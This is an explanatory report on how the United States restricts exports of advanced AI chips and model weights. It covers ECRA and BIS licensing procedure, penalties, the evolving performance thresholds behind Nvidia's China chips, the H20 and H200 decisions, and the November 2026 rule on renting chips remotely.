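# How the United States and its allies restrict exports of advanced AI chips and model weights

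## The laws and agencies behind American export controls

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries, or to particular people and companies abroad. Governments have long used them for weapons and for "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military uses, such as precision machine tools and encryption software. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. Several allies restrict the machines that make such chips. The United States has also restricted AI models themselves, though for a shorter time.

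The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces American export rules for dual-use items. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a general statute that does not mention AI chips or AI models. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) advises on export licences. Under procurement law, the Pentagon can also designate a company a "supply-chain risk" and exclude its products from government contracts, but this designation neither licenses nor bans exports.

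### Why chips and model weights matter

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly as the model works through text, images or computer code, so that its outputs improve. Each round takes a vast number of multiplications and additions, which thousands of chips can divide up and do at once. Developers therefore train their largest models for weeks or months on clusters of specialised chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Using the finished model also takes chips, since every answer requires new calculations with the weights. A developer with too few chips can still build and sell a model, but it will train more slowly or at a smaller scale, and serve fewer customers.

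BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000, as does one that does 500 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers.

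A government can seize a crate of chips at a port, but it has no comparable way to recall a model weights file once somebody has copied it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model. Most leading American developers keep their best weights on their own servers and sell hosted access, in which customers send questions over the internet and get back answers. Customers can also use chips remotely by renting computing power in a distant data centre, without taking delivery of the hardware. Neither arrangement moves a chip or a weights file across a border, so both fit awkwardly into a body of law that developed around shipments.

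### Three statutes, none of them about AI

Congress passed ECRA as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. The same act repealed most of the U.S. Code chapter that held ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, which had lapsed in 2001. For the 17 years after that lapse, presidents kept the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in force by declaring a national emergency and relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). ECRA gave the EAR a permanent legal basis again, and a transition clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transition provisions*, preserved existing rules and licences. The regulations are therefore older than the statute that now authorises them, and parts of the licensing procedure date from 1996.

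ECRA's central grant of power is broad. Under section 4812 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to American jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner makes the transfer. A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer puts it in new hands within the same foreign country. Gifts, loans between subsidiaries and contributions to joint ventures count as much as sales. Section 4813 empowers the Secretary of Commerce to list controlled items, list dangerous foreign persons and end uses, issue licences with conditions, make exceptions to the licence requirement, and take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit.

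IEEPA remains in force alongside ECRA. The Treasury Department uses it for financial sanctions, and it also limits BIS, because section 4813(b) forbids the use of ECRA to control items that the President cannot control under IEEPA. These items include "informational materials" such as books and films, which are exempt under a provision that lawyers call the Berman Amendment. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order that cut off access to two models of the AI developer Anthropic, treats the Berman Amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. That reading seems to conflict with the wording of section 4813(b). The conflict could matter because one lawsuit against the order already argues that the models and their outputs are informational materials.

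The third statute, the Arms Export Control Act, covers military articles and services. The State Department administers it with its own list and licences. ECRA calls for coordination between this system and the Commerce Department's. AI chips are commercial products, sold mostly to data centres, so they fall under the Commerce Department's system.

None of the three statutes contains an AI-specific threshold, standard or procedure. They do not specify how powerful a chip must be before it needs a licence, what makes a model dangerous, or what evidence the government must have before restricting one. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code comes closest by requiring a standing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, but it leaves the choice of technologies to the executive branch. Every number in the later cases comes from the EAR, and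 BIS can change these numbers without congressional approval. Rozenshtein thinks this is inadequate for AI models, and argues that Congress should supply meaningful standards and a defined process if the government intends to block and restore access to them.

ECRA's general aims offer only loose guidance. The policy statement in the U.S. Code treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security and requires the government to keep evaluating how controls affect the competitiveness of American firms. Section 4813 also calls for a process to assess whether foreign goods of comparable quality are plentiful enough to make a control ineffective. ECRA does not rank these aims, so people who want tight limits on chips for China can cite its security purposes, while those who want Chinese customers to keep buying American chips can cite its provisions on leadership and foreign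 availability.

### From product to licence

Suppose a company in California wants to ship servers full of advanced AI chips to a data centre operator in Shanghai.

A company that wants to export AI chips first has to establish whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply. They cover anything that leaves the United States, but the chips may be made in Taiwan and shipped from there. In that case, the foreign direct product rule can extend the EAR to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment. Since nearly all advanced chip factories use some American equipment, the rule lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control chips that never enter the United States. The rule has several versions, with different conditions on the product's destination and recipient.

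Each entry on BIS's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. For a few months in 2025, the list also had an entry for model weights, 4E091. An exporter who cannot tell where a product belongs may ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. Commerce must consult Defense, State and Energy on how to classify significant items.

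An item's classification determines which destinations require a licence. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sort countries into groups. Group D:5 lists the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and exporting advanced chips to China requires a licence.

The exporter must then check the buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Sales to a listed buyer may require a licence even for ordinary goods that others in the same country could receive without one. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. The EAR may also require a licence, whatever the servers' classification, if the exporter knows that they will support, for example, a weapons programme or a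 military intelligence service. These checks depend on the buyer's honesty, and they don't prevent what enforcement officials call diversion, in which an item is sold lawfully and then passed on to someone who could not lawfully have bought it.

A licence requirement can also arise without any shipment, through the rule on deemed exports. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an engineer from China on a work visa opens controlled source code in a Texas office, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule does not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and the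 rule excludes object code, the form of a program that machines run. It is unsettled whether hosted access to a model counts as a release.

Finally, BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company without issuing a public rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter saying that a named transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, that the government does not publish them, and that they often precede a public restriction. The statutory basis for the letters is wider than the article suggests. The article ties the power to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, which section 4813(e) of ECRA covers, but section 4813(a)(15) separately provides for individual notice that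 a licence "is required to export", without mentioning weapons. The regulations that BIS cites in a particular letter may be narrower than the statute.

### How the government decides

The California company applies to BIS electronically and pays no fee, because ECRA forbids charging one. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Defense concentrates on items that BIS controls for reasons of national security or regional stability, and BIS cites regional stability as its reason for controlling advanced AI chips. The Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration assesses the technology and the buyer and prepares the department's position.

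The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of the EAR, sets a time limit for each stage of license review. The limits total 90 days if the departments disagree at every stage.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Outside review | Defense, State and Energy each recommend | 30 | 39 |
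| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14, then 5 to appeal | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Secretary of Commerce in the chair | 11, then 5 to appeal | 90 |
| President | The President | No limit in the regulation | – |

When BIS first checks an application, it can approve it, return it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to the other departments. A department that wants a refusal must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. A department that doesn't respond within 30 days counts as having no objection. If the recommendations conflict, the case goes to the Operating Committee. The committee's chair, a Commerce appointee, hears the departments and then decides alone. ECRA instead provides for a majority vote of the committee on a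 few subjects, including "emerging or foundational technology."

The Pentagon therefore cannot veto a licence, but it can appeal a decision to higher levels. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the next two. The Secretary of Defense can take a dispute over a single chip licence to the President, though the appeals may be a formality if the President has already decided.

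The 90-day limit can also stretch, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, officials check the buyer abroad, or Washington seeks assurances from another government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page describes the committee's 14-day limit as an average. In ECRA, Congress expressed the view that BIS should generally finish reviewing an application within 30 days.

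The EAR often set a policy for a whole class of licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", regulators start by assuming they will refuse and the exporter must persuade them otherwise, while "case-by-case review" carries no such assumption. Much of the argument over chips for China is about which of the two applies. ECRA also requires refusal of exports that would significantly harm the American defence industrial base. Such harm includes reducing the supply of American-made items that the Pentagon or another agency is likely to buy for national security, so the requirement could matter when chips are scarce.

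If BIS intends to refuse a license, it must write to the applicant within five days of the decision with its legal basis and, as far as security allows, its specific reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department.

### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act ordinarily requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, and defend the final rule in court if it is challenged as arbitrary. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts ECRA from nearly all of these requirements, including those on judicial review. BIS can therefore issue a chip rule that takes effect the same day, though it often invites comments anyway. Rozenshtein describes the "is informed" letter as a way to avoid the delay of public comment.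 BIS doesn't strictly need a letter for that, but a letter lets it impose a restriction secretly and on a single target.

Congress kept a few checks on the executive branch. The President must notify one committee in each chamber, and explain the purpose, before amending the EAR. A letter to one company does not amend the EAR, so it does not require this notice. BIS must offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty under either the main export provisions or the separate ones on foreign boycotts. A company that has broken no rule but objects to a licence refusal or its place on the Entity List gets no such hearing.

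A company can still sue on grounds that do not depend on the Administrative Procedure Act. One is that the agency violated the Constitution. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged the EAR's limits on publishing encryption software, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The other is that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or outside its legal powers. The Chinese textile company Changji Esquel tried this after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because Esquel was unlikely to show the clear and extreme breach of the statute that such a claim requires. Companies most often beat other agencies by arguing that the agency weighed the evidence unreasonably or explained its decision poorly. Judges do not consider those arguments in an *ultra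 vires* case, so an exporter's practical remedy is usually to negotiate.

### Penalties

Under section 4819 of the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules can be fined up to $1 million, and individuals can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The Justice Department prosecutes these cases. It is also a crime to attempt or conspire to break the rules, to make false statements to officials, or to deal in an item knowing that it has been exported illegally or is about to be.

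BIS imposes civil penalties itself and does not need to prove that a violation was wilful. The maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to $374,474 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). It did not rise in 2026 because the government shutdown had prevented the collection of the October 2025 price data on which the formula depends (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The fixed sum hardly matters for AI chips, since the maximum penalty on a $50 million shipment of servers, for example, is $100 million. BIS can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting controlled items, and a ban may cost a firm that depends on foreign sales more than the fine.

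Penalties have risen sharply. The head of BIS, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee in July that the bureau had imposed $16 million in monetary penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties in 2026 as in 2025. He was requesting funding at the time, and a few large cases account for much of such totals. Three settlements he singled out from the preceding year total $383 million, and they involved chipmaking equipment (Applied Materials, $252 million), chip design software (Cadence, $95 million), and microelectronics and automotive software (Bosch, $36 million). These settlements are evidence that BIS now fines large suppliers heavily, but they are little evidence of how often it catches smuggled AI chips. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank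 CSIS, adds that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed as penalties have risen.

### The size of the bureau

BIS agents can carry firearms, make arrests, run undercover companies and inspect goods after delivery, but there are few of them. Kessler put the enforcement unit at 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal 2026, with 25 officials stationed overseas to cover every controlled product in every country. He said the unit has more cases and leads than it can handle. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that funded positions across the bureau grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024. Much of the added funding went to controls on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and to an office that polices foreign technology in American supply chains.

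The administration requested $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for fiscal 2026, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary of the final act. For 2027, the administration requested $450 million and a total of 1,077 positions, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports. The enforcement unit would more than double, to 669 positions, with 65 officials abroad. The House bill provides the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate version provides $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Either amount would be a large increase, but GAO found that the bureau has no long-term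 workforce plan and last tried to draw up a bureau-wide one in 2016.

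## Nvidia's chips for China and the changing performance limits

BIS has changed its limits on AI chips repeatedly since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips for China that fell just below them. Nvidia had a large market to protect, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it once had a near monopoly on AI data-centre chips in China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

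### The 2022 rule and the A800 and H800

The US government first restricted Nvidia's AI chip exports to China by letter on 26 August 2022. The letter required a licence for the A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, and for its faster successor, the H100. The public rule followed on 7 October, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

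The new control-list entry, 3A090, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to score at least 4,800 on an early version of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of calculating speed, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

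The second condition limited link speed to restrict chips suited to large training clusters. Chips in these clusters have to pass intermediate results to one another, and they cannot do useful work while waiting for data.

Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips. The A800, announced in November 2022, calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's calculating speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Neither needed a licence, although the H800's calculating speed was more than three times the limit. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia designed its China chips around link speed.

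### Total processing performance and performance density

On 17 October 2023 BIS announced a revision that dropped the link-speed test. The new text, which the Federal Register (2023) carried eight days later, replaced the old entry with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. They use two measures, the first of which is TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The calculation uses the chip's theoretical maximum, but leaves out the gain from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia advertises the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity,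 and the figure without it is half that, or about 989 trillion. Manufacturers already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so this figure doesn't need to be doubled, and the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains the density measure as a way to counter buyers who cannot get one large chip and might combine several small ones instead. The thresholds, which Export Compliance Daily sets out in part, are as follows:

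| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres would have a density of about 6.7, so it would fall under 3A090.a even though its TPP is less than half of 4,800. If the chip had the same TPP but an area of 800 square millimetres, its density would be 2.5 and it would fall under neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b.

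CSET adds a third criterion, which is whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The lower thresholds do not apply to gaming or workstation chips with a TPP below 4,800. The 2023 rule also created an exception for data-centre chips in 3A090.b, which lets exporters notify BIS before a shipment instead of applying for a licence.

BIS explained that chips below the 2022 parameters were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The A800 and H800 both exceed the revised performance limit of 4,800, so they could no longer be sold to China without a licence.

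### The H20 and what TPP leaves out

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Because its TPP is above 1,600, its density also had to be below 3.2. Nvidia kept the density to 2.9 by using the H100's large piece of silicon, about 814 square millimetres, and disabling much of its calculating capacity.

The published specifications of Nvidia's main chips show what each version gave up:

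| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its stored data, and it matters most when people use a finished model. A language model generates its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read a large part of the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models, and neither TPP nor performance density accounted for its memory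 bandwidth.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS did not change the thresholds in 3A090. The public learned of the restriction from Nvidia's disclosure to investors.

The strict restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the United States would receive 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had negotiated it down. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accepted the same terms for its China chip, the MI308. At the end of August Nvidia told investors that the government expected the payment but had not published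 any regulation requiring it.

### The decision to allow the H200

Allowing sales of the H200 is a different kind of concession, because Nvidia did not weaken the chip for China. It calculates as fast as the H100, has faster memory than that chip, and has a TPP nearly seven times the H20's. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* recounts. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the decision came after Trump's October summit with President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and that 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States.

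The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into the EAR on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. The limits are just high enough to include both chips that the rule names as examples. One of them, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

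An applicant has to meet several conditions to qualify for case-by-case review:

- Exports must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The total TPP of the product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States.
- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and these users must not get remote access to them.
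- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- A cloud provider that receives the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before export.

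The 50% cap is looser than it may sound because the American total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. A chip that has sold well for two years therefore starts with a large allowance. If American customers had bought two million H200s, for example, Nvidia could apply to send one million to China. The cap also compares sales of a single product, without accounting for China's total computing power.

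The law firm Covington (2026) points out that reexports and exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia cannot ship the chips directly to China. It has to bring them to the United States for testing and export them from there. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia also remain under the presumption of denial, even though exports to its data centre in China can receive case-by-case review.

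How well these conditions work depends on how carefully BIS checks the applications, and some evidence suggests it rushed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, describes a clearance for New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted company. New Matrix was to assemble H200 servers. If the account is right, the customer checks missed the empty office, which a visit could have revealed.

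### Can the government charge for a licence?

Article I of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly, striking down a tax on insurance for exported goods in *United States v. IBM* (1996) and a harbour charge on exports that rose with the value of the cargo in *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998). The government may charge exporters a genuine fee for a service, but the amount must correspond fairly to their use of it. A payment of 15% or 25% of sales is not tied to the cost of reviewing a licence.

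Nvidia's payments may also violate ECRA's ban on application fees. The government could reply that Nvidia pays on its sales, not its applications. That reading seems strained if BIS would refuse the licence without the payment, because Nvidia would then be paying for a favourable decision.

In August 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the 15% arrangement. One defence is that Nvidia agreed to pay voluntarily, so the payment is a contract and not a tax. But a company that cannot sell without a licence has little choice, and Congress wrote the fee ban for that situation. A second defence is that H20s shipped directly from Taiwan to China never leave "any State", which would exempt them from the constitutional ban but not from ECRA's.

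The H200 arrangement gave the government a better answer to the constitutional ban on export taxes, because it moved the charge from exports to imports, which the ban doesn't cover. JD Supra describes the 25% payment Trump announced in December as a fee, but Trump called it a tariff. In January the administration imposed a 25% tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the tariff and the licensing rule took effect in parallel and used the same performance thresholds. The licensing rule sends the chips through the United States, where customs officers can collect the tariff before the chips leave again. BIS requires testing in the "customs territory", which probably prevents exporters from avoiding the duty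 by testing chips in a foreign-trade zone.

A challenger could still argue that the 25% tariff is in substance an export tax. It exempts chips for American data centres, so much of its burden falls on chips that are only passing through the country. It is also odd to treat imports as a security threat when they will be re-exported to China. But courts have given presidents wide latitude under section 232, and the tariff is formally an import tax because it is collected on import. It therefore looks considerably safer in court than the 15% revenue share.

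A judge may never decide whether the charge is legal. Nvidia pays it and is the obvious company to bring a lawsuit, but it needs the government to keep granting licences. Competitors and members of Congress would struggle to show that the charge injures them directly.

### Beijing's limits on imports

US permission to sell the H200 to China has led to far fewer deliveries than supporters or critics of the decision might have expected, largely because of the Chinese government. Beijing had already shown reluctance over the H20. On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to license that chip again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its alleged security risks. When BIS issued the H200 rule in January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had described China as "rejecting" the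 H200.

By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing began to let some in during the summer, and the first deliveries came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

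Chinese officials appear to want Nvidia's H200 chips mainly for training AI models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites earlier reporting that officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. For running models, Beijing wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors. The H200 is most useful to China in training, where domestic chips have yet to match it. Limiting it to training also leaves a large market for Chinese chipmakers.

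According to the same report, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, pending permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the stored chips had already cleared US export controls and needed only Beijing's approval.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had little commercial reason to send more, because hundreds of thousands of chips were already waiting in Hong Kong. Politics may also have played a part. CBS News' *Nvidia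 says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of Nvidia's China business after Huang's resignation the week before. Huang has since returned as chief executive.

Sales of $2.4 billion seem too low for a stockpile of 600,000 chips, since that would be only $4,000 per chip. An eight-chip H200 server sold in China for about 2 million yuan in late 2025, or more than $30,000 per chip including the rest of the server, and its price had tripled by October 2026. Earlier sales cannot easily explain the gap, given what Kessler told Congress in July. Nvidia may not have counted some of the stored chips as sales yet, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high. That estimate comes from two unnamed people and is less reliable than the revenue figure.

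The United States still bars sales of Blackwell chips to China. BNN Bloomberg reported in October that American controls do not allow sales of the B300, the data-centre chip of that generation, to Chinese buyers. They can buy Blackwell servers only on the black market.

Chinese companies have turned instead to the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million, but one person familiar with the matter said Nvidia could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that the company may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Some buyers have probably ordered more than they need because they expect to receive only a fraction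 of their orders.

### Whether to sell China weaker chips

Supporters of licensed sales argue that Chinese companies will buy AI chips anyway, and that it is better for American security if they buy from Nvidia. Developers who write for Nvidia's chips and software find it hard to switch. If Nvidia leaves, Chinese rivals gain customers, research money, and many developers who improve their software. Huang has warned that restrictions could help Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release on the January rule, Kessler similarly said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

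Opponents of the sales answer that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, and that the same chips can train commercial and military models. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. Opposition in Congress comes from both parties. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, calling in December for the door to be "slammed shut" if advanced chips are going to China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security.

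Part of the disagreement is over whether to judge a chip's danger by what it can do or by how far it trails the chips American developers have. In 2023 BIS looked at what a chip could do, and decided that even chips well below the H100 could help train military AI. The H200 is at least as capable as the H100. The January 2026 rule makes more sense if the goal is to preserve the American lead, because American developers now have Blackwell chips with more than twice the H200's TPP. A standard based on that lead will permit stronger exports each time Nvidia releases a new generation, while a fixed limit may eventually restrict chips that China can make for itself.

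The number of chips sold complicates both standards. If each RTX PRO 5500 had a TPP just under 4,800, three million of them would have the same total TPP as 900,000 H200s. Nvidia might deliver 10% of that number, equivalent to 90,000 H200s, and workstation cards are harder to combine for training because they lack fast links. Still, the American limits on chips for China apply to each chip and, apart from the 50% condition in the January rule, do little to control how many a customer can accumulate.

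The payments fit poorly with either side's argument. If H20s or H200s would help the Chinese military, a 15% or 25% charge does not make them safer. If they are harmless, or selling them weakens Huawei, a charge that raises their price discourages sales the policy is meant to allow. The charge mainly gives the Treasury a financial interest in the sales.

Beijing's conduct in 2026 weakens the argument for selling Nvidia chips to China to make it dependent on them. The Chinese government has kept most H200s out, allowed some in for training and told companies to favour domestic chips for other work. China therefore gets help where its own industry is weakest, but Nvidia doesn't get the broad market that was supposed to hold Huawei back. The large orders for RTX PRO 5500s show that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia when they can get it. Sales might therefore create more dependence if Beijing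 allowed them, but Washington can't force it to do so by licensing exports.

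## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's chips without importing them. A developer in Beijing can rent a cluster in Malaysia, send its training data there over the internet, and download the finished model. Renting abroad could also give Chinese developers access to Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed an American licence for large rentals of this kind. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and BIS may revise it after reading public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS relied on ECRA to skip the usual advance notice, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

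### Why the export rules did not cover rented chips

The gap dates from January 2009, when BIS issued an advisory opinion that rented computing power was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software that foreign customers could use over the internet but not download.

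BIS closed part of the gap in November 2023, when it began to require licences for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore then needed a licence to buy H100s, but a Singaporean company could still buy them without one and rent them to that subsidiary.

For a while, exporters were unsure whether even the 2023 requirement still applied. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had made it part of a new worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration announced four months later it would not enforce. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in force.

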